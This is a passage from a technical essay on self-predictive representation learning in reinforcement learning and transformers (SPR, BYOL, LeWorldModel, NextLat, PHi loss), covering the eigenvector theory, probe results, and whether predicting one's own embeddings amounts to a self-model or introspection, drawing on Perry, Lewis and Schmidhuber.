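When the columns are eigenvectors, $f$ is the sum of their squared eigenvalues. It is largest for the $k$ eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are furthest from zero, which are called the leading eigenvectors. Under these assumptions, the prediction loss for $n$ states is $(k-f)/n$, so it falls as $f$ rises. For a two-number embedding of the track, the lowest loss is 0.07, from the first two rows of the table. The last two rows would give 0.43.

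Any two perpendicular columns that span the same plane have the same loss, so a trained encoder may spread the left-right feature over both of its numbers. The encoder could still record the cart's side of the track perfectly well, but not necessarily in a single coordinate.

The first row of the table shows a limit of the non-collapse theorem. The theorem constrains the columns of $\Phi$, but an encoder has collapsed when its rows are all the same. A single column of (0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50) has length 1 and so satisfies the theorem, but it gives every position the same embedding. It is also the leading eigenvector, because the rows of any transition matrix sum to 1. A one-number encoder that reached the best possible value of $f$ on this track would therefore be useless. With two or more numbers, the columns must stay perpendicular, so at least one of them has to vary across states.

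Predicting further ahead strengthens the bias toward slow features. An $n$-step target replaces $T$ with $T^n$, which has the same eigenvectors but raises each eigenvalue to the $n$th power. At five steps, the longest horizon in SPR, the eigenvalue for the left-right feature falls from 0.85 to 0.45, and the eigenvalue for being at an end falls from 0.50 to 0.03.

### Where convergence fails

The theorem guarantees that $f$ doesn't fall, and that is weaker than guaranteeing that it reaches its maximum. Tang and colleagues illustrate the gap with two states, A and B, and a system that changes state with probability 0.9 at each step:

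$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvectors are $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, with eigenvalue 1, and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, with eigenvalue −0.8. A one-number embedding is a mixture of them with weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$, where $\alpha^2+\beta^2=1$, and the predictor is the number $P = \alpha^2 - 0.8\beta^2$. The encoder's rate of change is proportional to $P$, so learning also stops when $P$ is zero, which happens when $\alpha$ is ±0.67 and $\beta$ is ±0.75.

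Tang and colleagues write that a run starting near $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ ends at one of these mixtures. Their own theorem rules this out, because $f$ can't fall, and in this example $f = P^2$ is 0.64 at $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ and 0 at the mixtures. (They also swap the printed values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which would make $P$ equal to 0.2.) Solving the equation shows that the run settles at $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, and that about 46 percent of randomly chosen starting directions lead there. Their broader conclusion that training can miss the leading eigenvector still holds. Missing it helps in this case because $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ gives A and B the same embedding, while $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ distinguishes them.

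Symmetry is a more serious restriction. A program that mostly pushes the cart to the right violates it, and also violates the assumption that all states are equally common, because the cart will spend most of its time at the right-hand end. In simulations with random asymmetric matrices, $f$ sometimes dipped but rose well above its starting value over the whole run, though not always to the maximum.

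The method can also fail almost completely when the matrix is asymmetric. In one three-state example from Tang and colleagues, states 1 and 2 both lead to state 2 or 3 with equal probability, and state 3 always leads to state 1. Grouping states by where they lead puts 1 with 2, but grouping them by where the system came from puts 2 with 3. The same encoder has to encode both the input and the target, and in simulation $f$ mostly stayed at its starting value.

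Their remedy is to train two encoders. One predicts the other's embedding of the next state, while the other predicts backward in time. This solved the three-state example, but the results with deep networks were less clear. On 30 tasks in a simulated 3D world, the two-way method did about as well overall as the ordinary one. Scores on some tasks rose by as much as 0.4, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance, and scores on others fell.

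### Prediction with and without the action

The matrix $T$ combines how the environment responds to each action with how often the agent takes it. SPR and most practical methods give the action to the predictor, but the analysis by Tang and colleagues mostly leaves it out. *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Guo and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to predictors that receive the action. Each action $a$ has its own transition matrix $T_a$ and its own predictor, which under similar assumptions is $P_a = \Phi^\top T_a \Phi$. $T$ is the average of the matrices $T_a$, weighted by the policy's action probabilities.

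The two-state system shows the difference. Let the agent choose between "stay", which leaves the state alone, and "switch", which changes it, and let it switch with probability $p$. The eigenvalues of $T$ are then 1 and $1-2p$. Use a two-number embedding whose columns are the two eigenvectors, so that A becomes (0.71, 0.71) and B becomes (0.71, −0.71). To predict the second number, the predictor multiplies its current value by the entry in this table:

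| Input to the predictor | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding only | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Embedding and the action "stay" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Embedding and the action "switch" | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Without the action as an input, the entry depends on how often the agent switches. Someone who knew how the environment works could calculate the agent's switching probability from it as $p = (1-P)/2$, where $P$ now stands for that one entry. When the predictor receives the action, its table describes what each action does and contains no information about how often the agent takes it.

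It would be wrong to conclude that the predictor without action inputs has learned something about the agent as such. Suppose the agent does nothing at all and the environment changes state by itself with probability 0.9. The sequence of states has exactly the same statistics, training finds the same −0.8, and the number is now a fact about the environment. Mixed cases are possible too. If the agent switches with probability $q$ and the environment independently flips with probability $r$, the entry is

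$$(1-2q)(1-2r).$$

An agent that switches one time in ten, in an environment that flips every time, also produces −0.8. State embeddings alone can't distinguish these cases, because separating the agent's effects from the environment's requires some record of the agent's actions. With actions as inputs, the entries become $1-2r$ for "stay" and $-(1-2r)$ for "switch", which isolates the environment's contribution.

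### How actions change the encoder

Giving the action to the predictor also changes which features the encoder keeps. To derive this, Khetarpal and colleagues assume that every $T_a$ is symmetric, that all of them have the same eigenvectors, and that the agent picks each action equally often in every state. They note that unequal frequencies are fine too, provided that they don't depend on the state. Each eigenvector then has one eigenvalue $\lambda_a$ per action. Without action inputs, the best encoder keeps the eigenvectors with the largest squared average eigenvalue. With them, it keeps those with the largest average squared eigenvalue. The two quantities differ by a variance:

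$$\mathbb{E}_a[\lambda_a^2] = \bigl(\mathbb{E}_a[\lambda_a]\bigr)^2 + \operatorname{Var}_a(\lambda_a).$$

For the feature that separates A from B, the eigenvalue is 1 under "stay" and −1 under "switch", so the left side is always 1. The right side is 0.64 + 0.36 when the agent switches with probability 0.9, and 0 + 1 when it switches with probability 0.5. In the second case, the current state doesn't help predict the next one unless the predictor also knows the action.

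The difference matters when the encoder is too small to keep every feature. Suppose the environment also contains a lamp that switches on or off with probability 0.02 at each step, whatever the agent does, so that its eigenvalue is 0.96. Suppose also that the encoder outputs only two numbers, one of which is used for the constant feature. At $p = 0.9$ and without action inputs, the lamp scores 0.92 and the A-or-B feature scores 0.64, so the best encoder keeps the lamp and drops the only feature the agent can control. With action inputs, the A-or-B feature scores 1, so the best encoder keeps it instead of the lamp.

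So the variance term favors features on which the actions have different effects. Khetarpal and colleagues also built an objective that keeps only that term, and compared it with the other two. They generated random environments with 10 states and four actions, learned four-dimensional embeddings, and measured how well a linear function of each embedding could fit three quantities from reinforcement learning. The action-conditional embedding did about as well as the one learned without action inputs on the value of a state (an error of 6.48 against 6.32) and the value of an action (8.01 against 8.31, within the margin of error). It did clearly better on the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average choice (0.61 against 0.76).

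The variance-only embedding was best for the advantage, at 0.43, but very poor for the value of a state, with an error above 10,000. This is probably because the constant feature has eigenvalue 1 under every action, so its variance across actions is zero and the objective discards it. Without that feature, a linear function can't represent the overall level of the values.

The main comparison used deep networks, which satisfy few of the theory's assumptions. Khetarpal and colleagues added the prediction losses to existing reinforcement-learning agents and ran each combination ten times. On four small grid-world puzzles with keys, doors and objects to remember, the agent with action inputs did better than the one without them on three and about equally well on the fourth. It also did better at balancing a pole and driving a car out of a valley, and tied at swinging up a two-link arm. The advantage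 is consistent across two learning algorithms, but the comparison covers only seven small tasks, and the better scores don't show that the networks found the eigenvectors in the theory.

Even with action inputs, the encoder still depends on the policy. The averages in the variance relation weight each action by how often the agent takes it, so changing the policy can change which features the encoder learns. When Khetarpal and colleagues altered the policy and trained again, the action-conditional embedding moved the least of the three in 76 to 91 percent of runs. It still moved, and in one setting the average distances were close, at 0.035 with action inputs and 0.043 without.

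### Which states an encoder can merge

In the linear theory, the encoder keeps as many of the highest-ranked features as fit. The next-embedding condition of Ni and colleagues instead determines which situations an encoder can merge into one embedding, which is called a state abstraction.

In the system with the lamp, an encoder that records only A or B meets the condition, because the lamp doesn't affect whether the system switches. Encoders that record only the lamp, both, or nothing also meet it. Self-prediction can therefore yield several descriptions of the same environment, each containing everything needed to predict itself. The second requirement, that the embedding also predict the reward, narrows them down. If the agent earns a point for being in A, only encoders that distinguish A from B qualify, and the one that records the least leaves out the lamp.

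This idea resembles much older ones. Bisimulation, a notion from computer science, groups states that give the same reward and lead to the same groups with the same probabilities. When the agent can't see the full state, the natural counterpart is a belief state, a probability distribution over possible hidden states given everything observed so far. Ni and colleagues claim that both of these representations, along with SPR and several other methods for summarizing an agent's history, rest on self-prediction even though they look unrelated.

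The abstraction describes an encoder that meets the conditions exactly and has enough capacity to do so. A trained encoder can fall short of this, as in the lamp example. Under the linear theory, an encoder with only two numbers and no action inputs favors the lamp, even when reward depends entirely on A and B. Adding a reward loss, as SPR does, pushes the encoder toward A and B.

### What probes find in JEPA embeddings

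A deep network trained on images has no lookup table to inspect, and few world models offer another way to read the state they represent. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Simulation*, checked 163 papers that implement world models and found six that let a user query the state of individual objects or physical parameters while the model runs. Researchers therefore use probes, which work like linear evaluation but predict a known quantity, such as an object's position, instead of a category. The information is easy to extract if a linear probe succeeds, and present but more tangled if only a nonlinear probe does.

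LeWorldModel has no stop-gradient, so the non-collapse proof doesn't cover it, but its SIGReg penalty adds a similar constraint to the loss. The penalty pushes the embeddings toward a round cloud, in which the coordinates are uncorrelated, much like orthonormal columns, and average zero, so none of them can encode the constant feature.

Maes and colleagues probed it in three simulated environments. The table gives correlations between the probe's output and the true value, with DINO-WM for comparison.

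| Environment | Quantity | LeWorldModel, linear | LeWorldModel, nonlinear | DINO-WM, linear | DINO-WM, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms | Agent's position | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.824 | 0.999 |
| Push-T | Agent's position | 0.974 | 0.998 | 0.977 | 0.999 |
| Push-T | Block's position | 0.986 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Push-T | Block's angle | 0.902 | 0.990 | 0.979 | 0.995 |
| Robot arm and cube | Gripper's position | 0.991 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.999 |
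| Robot arm and cube | Joint positions | 0.706 | 0.742 | 0.808 | 0.870 |
| Robot arm and cube | Joint velocities | 0.095 | 0.386 | 0.763 | 0.852 |
| Robot arm and cube | Gripper's rotation | 0.124 | 0.213 | 0.828 | 0.917 |

LeWorldModel records where things are but loses much of the other information, and its predictions show the same pattern. When Maes and colleagues decoded long predicted sequences into images, the scene's layout and the cube's movement were preserved, but the gripper's orientation drifted. Images decoded early in training mostly showed slowly changing features. This is consistent with the linear theory, but it is weak evidence that the same mechanism is responsible.

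The score for joint velocity is low partly because the encoder sees one frame at a time, and a still image doesn't show motion. DINO-WM's 0.763 is therefore more surprising. It may be that a script controlled the arm during data collection, so the arm's posture in a single frame hints at where it was going. If so, the probe is partly relying on regularities in the script's behavior, and a high correlation doesn't establish that the encoder represents velocity.

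Correlation can also make a probe look more accurate than it is, because it doesn't measure errors of scale and offset. In Push-T, DINO-WM and LeWorldModel have almost the same linear correlation for the agent's position, but DINO-WM's squared error is 36 times larger.

Good probe scores don't guarantee good planning. In the two-room environment, LeWorldModel planned worst of the three world models, yet a linear probe recovers the agent's position from its embedding almost perfectly, as it does for PLDM. Maes and colleagues conclude that the embedding contains enough information and that the problem lies elsewhere, perhaps in the predictor or the planning procedure. The geometry of the embedding could also be the cause. A probe can learn to correct for distorted distances, but the planner uses the distance to the goal's embedding without correction.

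Maes and colleagues also tested the predictor directly by altering recorded sequences and measuring its error, which they call surprise. When an object jumped to a random place, the error rose significantly in all three environments. When an object suddenly changed color, the rise was smaller and not statistically significant. They interpret this as greater sensitivity to physical changes than to visual ones. The training data may partly explain the difference. If objects in an environment always keep the same color, encoding color doesn't improve prediction, so the model may have discarded it.

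The agent appears in these scenes, as a dot in Push-T and an arm in the cube task. LeWorldModel's embedding records the dot's position about as well as the block's. The dot is part of the image, so the encoder can learn its position the same way it learns the position of anything else that moves.

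## Does predicting its own embedding make a network model itself?

LeWorldModel's representation of the dot in Push-T is poor evidence of self-modeling, but the targets of latent prediction provide a better argument for it. LeWorldModel and the best-scoring version of SPR predict the numbers their own encoders are about to compute, and BYOL predicts the output of a lagging copy of its encoder. Each network is therefore predicting its own activity, or something very close to it.

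The argument is stronger because the predictor has to learn details specific to its own encoder. Two copies of the cart program that begin training with different random weights can learn different embeddings. In one, the first number of the embedding rises as the cart moves right, and in the other it falls. After a push to the right, the first program's predictor has to raise that number and the second program's has to lower it. The tracks are identical, so the difference between the predictors must come from the encoders. If the programs swapped predictors, both would be wrong every time the cart moved. The predictor also has to keep up with the encoder as it changes during training, which seems to be what protects BYOL from collapse. Because the predictor stores details of one particular encoder and follows its changes, it sounds a lot like a model of that encoder.

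The argument against calling this self-modeling is that an encoder with fixed weights and no randomness always gives the same embedding for the same frame, so any uncertainty about the next embedding is uncertainty about the next frame. An ideal predictor for that encoder has to model how the frames change, and the encoder only determines how the predictions are represented.

The best predictor also doesn't depend on whose encoder produces the embeddings. If a second program uses a frozen copy of a trained SPR encoder, as DINO-WM uses DINOv2, its best predictor is the same as the original program's, although only the original program is predicting "its own" embeddings. BYOL's learner even improved by predicting the outputs of a frozen random network that had never been a copy of it.

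SPR without data augmentation is a slight exception. Schwarzer and colleagues apply dropout to both of its encoders, switching off each unit at random with probability one half, so one screen can produce many embeddings. But the predictor receives no information about which units are off in the target encoder. Its best prediction is the middle of the possible embeddings, so it can't learn anything about the encoder's current state from the randomness.

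### An encoder with one weight

A very small example shows how little a predictor may need to know about its encoder. Let $x$ be the cart's distance from the middle of the track, and suppose that a spring pulls the cart back by a fifth of that distance at each step, so that $x' = 0.8x$. The encoder has one weight and outputs $z = wx$. The predictor multiplies this by a coefficient $p$. The loss is

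$$(pwx - 0.8wx)^2 = w^2x^2(p - 0.8)^2 .$$

The best coefficient is 0.8 for any $w$ except zero, where the encoder has collapsed and every coefficient predicts perfectly. If training doubled $w$ or reversed its sign, the predictor would not need to change, because its coefficient describes the spring and contains no information about the encoder.

Suppose training has finished with $w = 0.5$ in both the encoder and a separate target encoder. The cart is at 10 and about to move to 8. The table shows what happens if someone changes a weight while the program is running.

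| Change at run time | Current embedding | Prediction | Actual next embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Double the target encoder's weight | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| Double the weight of both encoders | 10 | 8 | 8 |

If only the target encoder's weight doubles, the prediction is half the true value, but the program doesn't detect the error and the coefficient stays at 0.8. Comparing the prediction with the target would reveal the error, but only the training procedure does that, and it has stopped. BYOL and SPR scale their vectors to length 1, which would cancel the doubling, but they would also fail to detect the error if the target encoder's weight changed sign.

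If both weights double, the predictor still gives the right answer without any information about the change. Its input doubles, so its output doubles too, and this matches the new target because doubling a number and then multiplying it by 0.8 gives the same result as multiplying first and then doubling. The same is true of a program like LeWorldModel, in which one encoder produces both the predictor's input and its target.

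If training resumed after the change to the target encoder, it would move the coefficient to 1.6 and the predictions would be right again. This is adaptation through retraining, which is also how a predictor stays matched to its encoder during ordinary training. Tracking the encoder at run time would require the prediction to change with the encoder while the predictor's weights stayed the same. The distinction is less clear for an agent that never stops learning, since its optimizer will eventually correct the predictor. But the correction doesn't reveal whether the encoder or the cart changed. If the encoders had stayed the same and the cart had started to follow $x' = 1.6x$, the program would have received the same pair of numbers, 5 and then 8, and training would also have moved the coefficient to 1.6.

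### Where the example stops generalizing

One-weight encoders are unusually forgiving. Suppose $x$ consists of two quantities, one that shrinks to 0.8 of its value at each step and one that shrinks to 0.5. If the encoder outputs them in that order, the predictor has to multiply its first input by 0.8 and its second by 0.5. If the encoder outputs them in the opposite order, the predictor needs the coefficients the other way round. In general, when the encoder is an invertible matrix $W$ and the data follow $x' = Ax$, the best predictor is

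$$P = WAW^{-1}.$$

The eigenvalues of $P$ are 0.8 and 0.5 whatever $W$ is, so they reflect the data. But the rest of $P$ depends on the basis the encoder uses, so the predictor also carries information about the encoder, as the example of the two cart programs with opposite codes suggested.

The predictor still doesn't track the encoder. Suppose one encoder computes both the input and the target, both quantities equal 10, and the encoder's outputs are swapped at run time. The current embedding is (10, 10) before and after the swap, so the prediction is (8, 5) both times. But the actual next embedding changes from (8, 5) to (5, 8).

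An encoder that discards information leaves a different trace. Suppose it combines the two quantities into a single number, $z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. If they vary equally and independently, the best coefficient is

$$p = \frac{0.8\,w_1^2 + 0.5\,w_2^2}{w_1^2 + w_2^2}.$$

This is 0.8 when the encoder keeps only the first quantity, 0.5 when it keeps only the second, and 0.65 when it weights them equally. Someone who knew how both quantities behave could work out from $p$ roughly how the encoder weights them. So latent prediction can leave information about the network's own encoder in the predictor's weights, but this information goes out of date as soon as the encoder changes.

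### Criteria for a self-model

These examples suggest three questions to ask of any training objective. The first is whether the target is a fact about the system. An SPR target is such a fact only in a weak sense, because apart from any dropout, all the variation between targets comes from the game. An observer who has the encoder's final weights can compute every later target from the screens alone.

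In the tracking test, researchers change the system while keeping the input fixed, then check whether its prediction about itself changes to match without retraining. The test needs more than one kind of change because a predictor can get one right by luck, for example when someone doubles the weight of a shared encoder.

These systems do not use their predictions as information about themselves when choosing actions. SPR's agent chooses its moves from reward estimates based on the current embedding, without using its predictor. LeWorldModel and V-JEPA 2-AC plan by using their predictors to estimate where an action will lead, but those predictions would be just as useful if the encoder were part of another system.

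Parts of these criteria come from research on introspection in language models, where predictions about oneself are usually reports in words. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, count a report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state is causally linked to the report. Their example is sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. A model has no direct access to this setting, but if a high temperature makes its sentences erratic and it infers the high temperature from them, its report counts. A model's account of how it wrote a poem does not count, because it probably imitates what human writers say. Google's Gemini, for example, included reading the poem aloud several times in its account. Comșa and Shanahan also cite a definition by Kammerer and Frankish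 that requires a system to be able to use the information for "online behavioural control", which is close to the third criterion.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think this account of introspection is too broad. If an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up, the person can correctly report a fever, and the fever caused the report, but this isn't introspection in any ordinary sense. They propose that an introspective process must be more reliable than any process of equal or lower computational cost that is available to a third party without special knowledge of the situation. A language model's report of its own sampling temperature fails this condition because another model can read the same sentences, and in their experiments models judged their own temperature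 no better than other models did.

The condition is a version of privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains the idea with hunger, which people can notice in themselves without watching their own behavior. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes privileged access as part of a model's computation that an external model cannot reach. Taken literally, this description would be hard to satisfy, since anyone with a network's weights can compute its activations. Comparing the resources that the network and an external model need to make the same prediction avoids this problem.

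In latent prediction, the predictor receives the current embedding directly, while an outsider who starts from the pixels has to run an encoder first. Under a literal reading of the privileged-access condition, the predictor may therefore have privileged access to the next embedding, even though it fails the tracking test. Song and colleagues note, about a similar case, that a shortcut to the value of a single neuron seems too low-level to count as introspection, and that their definition could exclude it. Privileged access also isn't necessary for a self-model, since a robot can use a model of its arm even if a bystander with a camera could build an equally good one.

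*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, by Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic, sets four conditions for a model's report on its internal state, and these are the closest match to the tracking test. The report must be accurate, and it must be grounded, meaning that a different internal state would have led to a different report. A model that has learned to call itself a transformer is accurate, but it isn't inspecting anything. The state's influence on the report must also be internal, so it can't depend on the model reading text it has already written. Finally, the report must come from a metacognitive representation, one that represents the state as a state. For example, the model must register that it has a thought about love, rather than just have an impulse to say "love". Lindsey has only indirect evidence for this last condition.

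The tracking test extends grounding to predictions that a system never puts into words, and it rules out retraining. Its requirement to hold the input fixed also has a precedent in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), which changes a model's hidden activations but not the visible text, so that the change can't reach the report through the text. The result can depend on what counts as input. The temperature report can pass if only the user's prompt is held fixed, but it fails if the model's own sentences also count as input, because the temperature affects the report only through those sentences.

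### Information about oneself and belief about oneself

A system could meet all three criteria without representing the information as being about itself. Perry's *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979) gives the classic example. Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realized that he was that shopper. He had correctly believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and rearranged the sack only when he came to believe "I am making a mess." In a variation, he sees his own reflection and takes it for someone else. His belief about the man in the mirror is true and is about Perry himself, but it makes him push his cart faster instead of stopping.

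Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, imagines two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest and throws down thunderbolts, but neither knows which of the two he is. Lewis concludes that to believe something about oneself is to ascribe a property to oneself, such as living on the tallest mountain. Perry instead explains first-person belief by the state the believer is in. Everyone can believe of Perry that he is making a mess, but only Perry can believe it by being in the state that people express with "I am making a mess". Some philosophers doubt that first-person belief needs special treatment, but Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, maintains that words like "I" are essential in the sense he intended.

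For machines, a practical version of the question is whether the information changes the behavior it should. A robot that sees its own jammed arm on a monitor and plans a path around it makes Perry's mistake with the mirror. If it stops sending commands to the jammed joint, it has at least connected the arm in the picture with the one it controls. A system can have a self-model without making this connection.

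### When the target is the network's own hidden state

The skeptical reply is harder to defend for language models, because an image encoder's embedding depends on one picture, while a language model's state also depends on what the network has retained from all the text it has processed. Most language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or parts of words) and compute a vector, called a hidden state, for each token.

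Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, adapted self-predictive learning to transformers. Their method, NextLat, still trains the transformer to predict the next token. It adds a small network that takes the final layer's hidden state $h_t$ and the next token $X_{t+1}$, and predicts the next hidden state. The token has the role that the action has in SPR, and a stop-gradient again holds the target constant. Perfect training would give

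$$p(h_{t+1} \mid h_t, X_{t+1}) = P(h_{t+1} \mid X_{1:t+1}),$$

where the left side is the small network's prediction and $X_{1:t+1}$ is the whole text so far. Teoh and colleagues point out that the transformer's own weights determine the right side, so the small network is learning how this particular transformer updates its state.

The method affects what the transformer's hidden states contain. Suppose a story puts a key in a red box on page one, and someone looks for the box on page three. An ordinary transformer can look back to page one when it needs the color, so its hidden states on page two don't have to contain it. NextLat's small network can't look back, so if the color will matter on page three, training pushes the transformer to keep it in every hidden state until then. Teoh and colleagues prove that if both the next-token and next-state predictions are perfect, each hidden state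 is a belief state, which here means it contains everything in the text so far that helps predict the rest. This follows because a hidden state gives the probabilities of the next token, the hidden state and that token together give the next hidden state, and these steps can be repeated to the end of the text.

Such a state is still about the text, and most of the benefits that Teoh and colleagues found concern the outside world. They trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan and tested whether a model identically continued two routes that had reached the same intersection and had the same destination. It did in 71 percent of cases under NextLat and 65 percent under ordinary training. When the researchers replaced three quarters of the model's turns with random legal ones, 95 percent of its trips remained valid under NextLat, compared with 85 percent under ordinary training. A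 rival method that predicts several tokens at once also reached 95 percent. The gains on ordinary language were small. A model with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 59.2 percent on a set of benchmarks with NextLat and 58.8 percent without it, and NextLat made it slightly worse at predicting the next token.

In theory, NextLat would get a mixed result on the tracking test. Suppose researchers leave the story unchanged but erase the transformer's activations at the word "red", so that they are unavailable to later tokens. The hidden state no longer contains the color, and the small network that receives this state correctly predicts a next state without the color. The prediction has changed to match what the system retains, even though the text is the same.

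Other changes would make the prediction wrong. If someone altered the transformer's weights so that it encoded colors differently, the small network would still apply the old rule. Altering only $h_t$ would change the prediction but not the actual next state, because later tokens in a transformer attend to earlier layers and never to the final layer's output. Even a correct prediction may not show whether the network lost the color or never had it, because a hidden state that has lost the color could look just like one produced by a story about a plain box.

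The transformer can generate text without the small network, but it is faster with it. The small network predicts several hidden states ahead, the output layer turns them into draft tokens, and the full transformer checks the whole draft at once. Models trained to predict only two steps ahead had 4.6 draft tokens accepted per round on Wikipedia text, and the method made generation up to 3.3 times faster. The draft is a forecast of the system's own output, and the system uses it to generate that output. If the small network went out of date, the transformer would reject more drafts and generation would slow down, so unlike the cart program, the system would have some sign that its forecast was wrong. It wouldn't act on that sign, however, because Teoh and colleagues kept the draft length fixed during generation.

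Herrmann, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2025), in *Measuring In-Context Computation Complexity via Hidden State Prediction*, predict hidden states for a different reason, to measure how much interesting computation a network is doing. The idea has a long history, since Schmidhuber proposed in 1992 that one recurrent network should predict the hidden state of another. The 2025 method inserts a "PHi layer" in the middle of a network, which passes each hidden state $h_t$ through a noisy code $z_t$. One part of the layer sees the hidden state and outputs a probability distribution $q$ over codes. Another part sees only the earlier codes and predicts a distribution $p$. The PHi loss is the divergence between them:

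$$L_{\text{PHi}}(t) = D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(q(\cdot \mid h_t) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid z_1, \dots, z_{t-1})\bigr).$$

It measures how much information in the new state was not predicted from the earlier ones. Because $p$ can use all the earlier codes, no single hidden state has to summarize the past, unlike in NextLat.

A network reading random tokens has a high error at predicting the next token, but its PHi loss is low because there is nothing worth storing. Both are low for sequences it has memorized. In the experiments with networks trained from scratch, the PHi loss was clearly higher only when each sequence followed new rules that the network had to work out as it read. The loss therefore depends on the network as well as the text, since rules that are new to one network may already be stored in the weights of another. (The same is true of the ordinary next-token loss, which is low for a text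 that the network has memorized.)

Repetition shows the role of memory most directly. When a random string repeats, the network has to carry the first copy through the PHi layer to predict the second, and the PHi loss rises. Herrmann and colleagues consider this a problem for their measure, because copying noise isn't interesting. But it is useful evidence about self-modeling, because it suggests that the measure responds to what the network stores even when the text contains no rules to learn.

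The PHi loss might also register a change that the cart program would miss. If someone disturbed $h_t$ in the middle of a text, the earlier codes would still predict the undisturbed state, so the loss would probably rise. The loss alone wouldn't show whether the disturbance or a surprising word had raised it. The network never receives the loss as an input. Training uses it to adjust the weights, but after that only the researchers read it. They suggest that future agents could receive it as a reward for exploring.

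Herrmann and colleagues also used PHi loss to choose between two solutions that a language model had written to the same math problem, one right and one wrong. The solution with the higher loss was the right one more often than expected by chance. The researchers made this choice themselves, but a program that made it would be using a measurement of its own hidden states to decide which answer to give.

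## Can a model of the world come to include the system that learns it?

An agent that records what it sees and does also collects data about itself. Its arm crosses the camera's view, and its actions change what happens next. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has worked on learned world models since 1990, argues that an agent that compresses such a record well will form an internal symbol for itself. If he is right, learning to predict the outside world will produce a self-model without a separate training objective.

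### Schmidhuber's self-symbol

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, describes an agent that stores its whole history of actions and observations and keeps trying to compress it. The agent can save space by creating a symbol, something like a pattern of activity across certain neurons, for anything that recurs. The sun comes up every day, so a reusable symbol for daylight saves space. The agent takes part in everything it senses and does, so a symbol for itself should save space too. Whenever that symbol is active, he writes, one could call the agent self-aware or conscious. A year earlier, *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007) had claimed that the stored history "anchors all it will ever know about itself and its role in the world."

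Leaving consciousness aside, the claim about compression is specific enough to examine. The agents he has in mind consist of two recurrent networks, which carry memory from one step to the next. A controller chooses actions, and a model network predicts what follows. *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments*, an early paper on this design, has the model network learn how environmental inputs relate to the agent's actions. Schmidhuber (2015), in *On Learning to Think*, gives a later version. At each step the model receives the current input, reward and action, and predicts the next input and reward. Training tries to make this sum small:

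$$\text{bits}_M + \text{bits}_H ,$$

where $\text{bits}_M$ is the length of a description of the network and $\text{bits}_H$ is the length of the corrections to its predictions over the whole history. The first term penalizes a network that simply memorizes noise.

Suppose each frame of the cart film has 100 pixels that are either light or dark, and the cart can be in 16 positions. Recording a frame pixel by pixel takes 100 bits. A model with a variable for the cart's position needs only 4 bits per frame, since $2^4 = 16$. If the model also learns exactly how a push moves the cart, it needs only the starting position, because the pushes determine the later ones. So if the cart is the program's body, a short description of the film includes a model of how that body responds to commands.

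It is less clear that this variable is a symbol of the self. The model would gain a variable for a lamp that the program can switch on for the same reason, and the score does not require the model to mark one variable as "me" and the other as "lamp".

The agent's presence in all the data is also a poor reason for a compressor to have a symbol for it. Recording an event with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is zero for a certain event. If the camera lens has a scratch, the compressor can store the scratch once, in its weights, and no neuron has to become active to indicate it. The same is true of anything about the agent that never changes. But Schmidhuber's self-symbol is a pattern that is active at some times and not at others. Compression favors such patterns for things that vary, like the position of an arm or whether the agent is moving, so it could produce many separate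 variables and no single symbol for the agent.

Compression can even work against separating the agent from others. Schmidhuber uses it to explain mirror neurons, which fire both when an animal acts and when it watches another animal do the same thing. The two events look alike, so a compressor saves space by using the same feature detectors for both. Recording who moved may still save space, because the agent's commands predict only its own movements. How much it saves depends on what the agent has encountered.

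The 2015 score doesn't reward learning the agent's policy either, because the model receives each action as an input, as in the two-state example. The 2008 paper describes encoding the entire history, including actions, and a compressor scored on that history would benefit from learning the agent's habits.

If a self-symbol did form, the 2015 design would let the agent use it. The controller has trainable connections to and from the model, so it can activate the model's internal units without the input that normally activates them. In an interview with Inverse, Schmidhuber describes waking up the neurons of the self-symbol as the agent "basically thinking of itself". The controller can also read the model's activations, and a footnote proposes letting it read the model's weights, though this would make the search much larger. The controller gets this information about the system's internals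 through its wiring rather than through compression.

The evidence for the self-symbol is thin. Schmidhuber told Inverse that his group has had it since 1991, and *Will we ever have Conscious Machines?* (2020) credits him with finding evidence for self-awareness in that year. But he cites no experiment for the claim in his 2008 argument, and the 1991 results described in *On Learning to Think* are of a different kind; one system, for example, learned to shift a simulated fovea (the sharp center of the visual field) until it found a target. Good evidence would be a pattern in a trained model that researchers could switch off, making predictions about the agent worse while leaving other predictions intact. Without a result like that, I consider the self-symbol a plausible guess about what compression produces.

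### Robots that learn their own bodies

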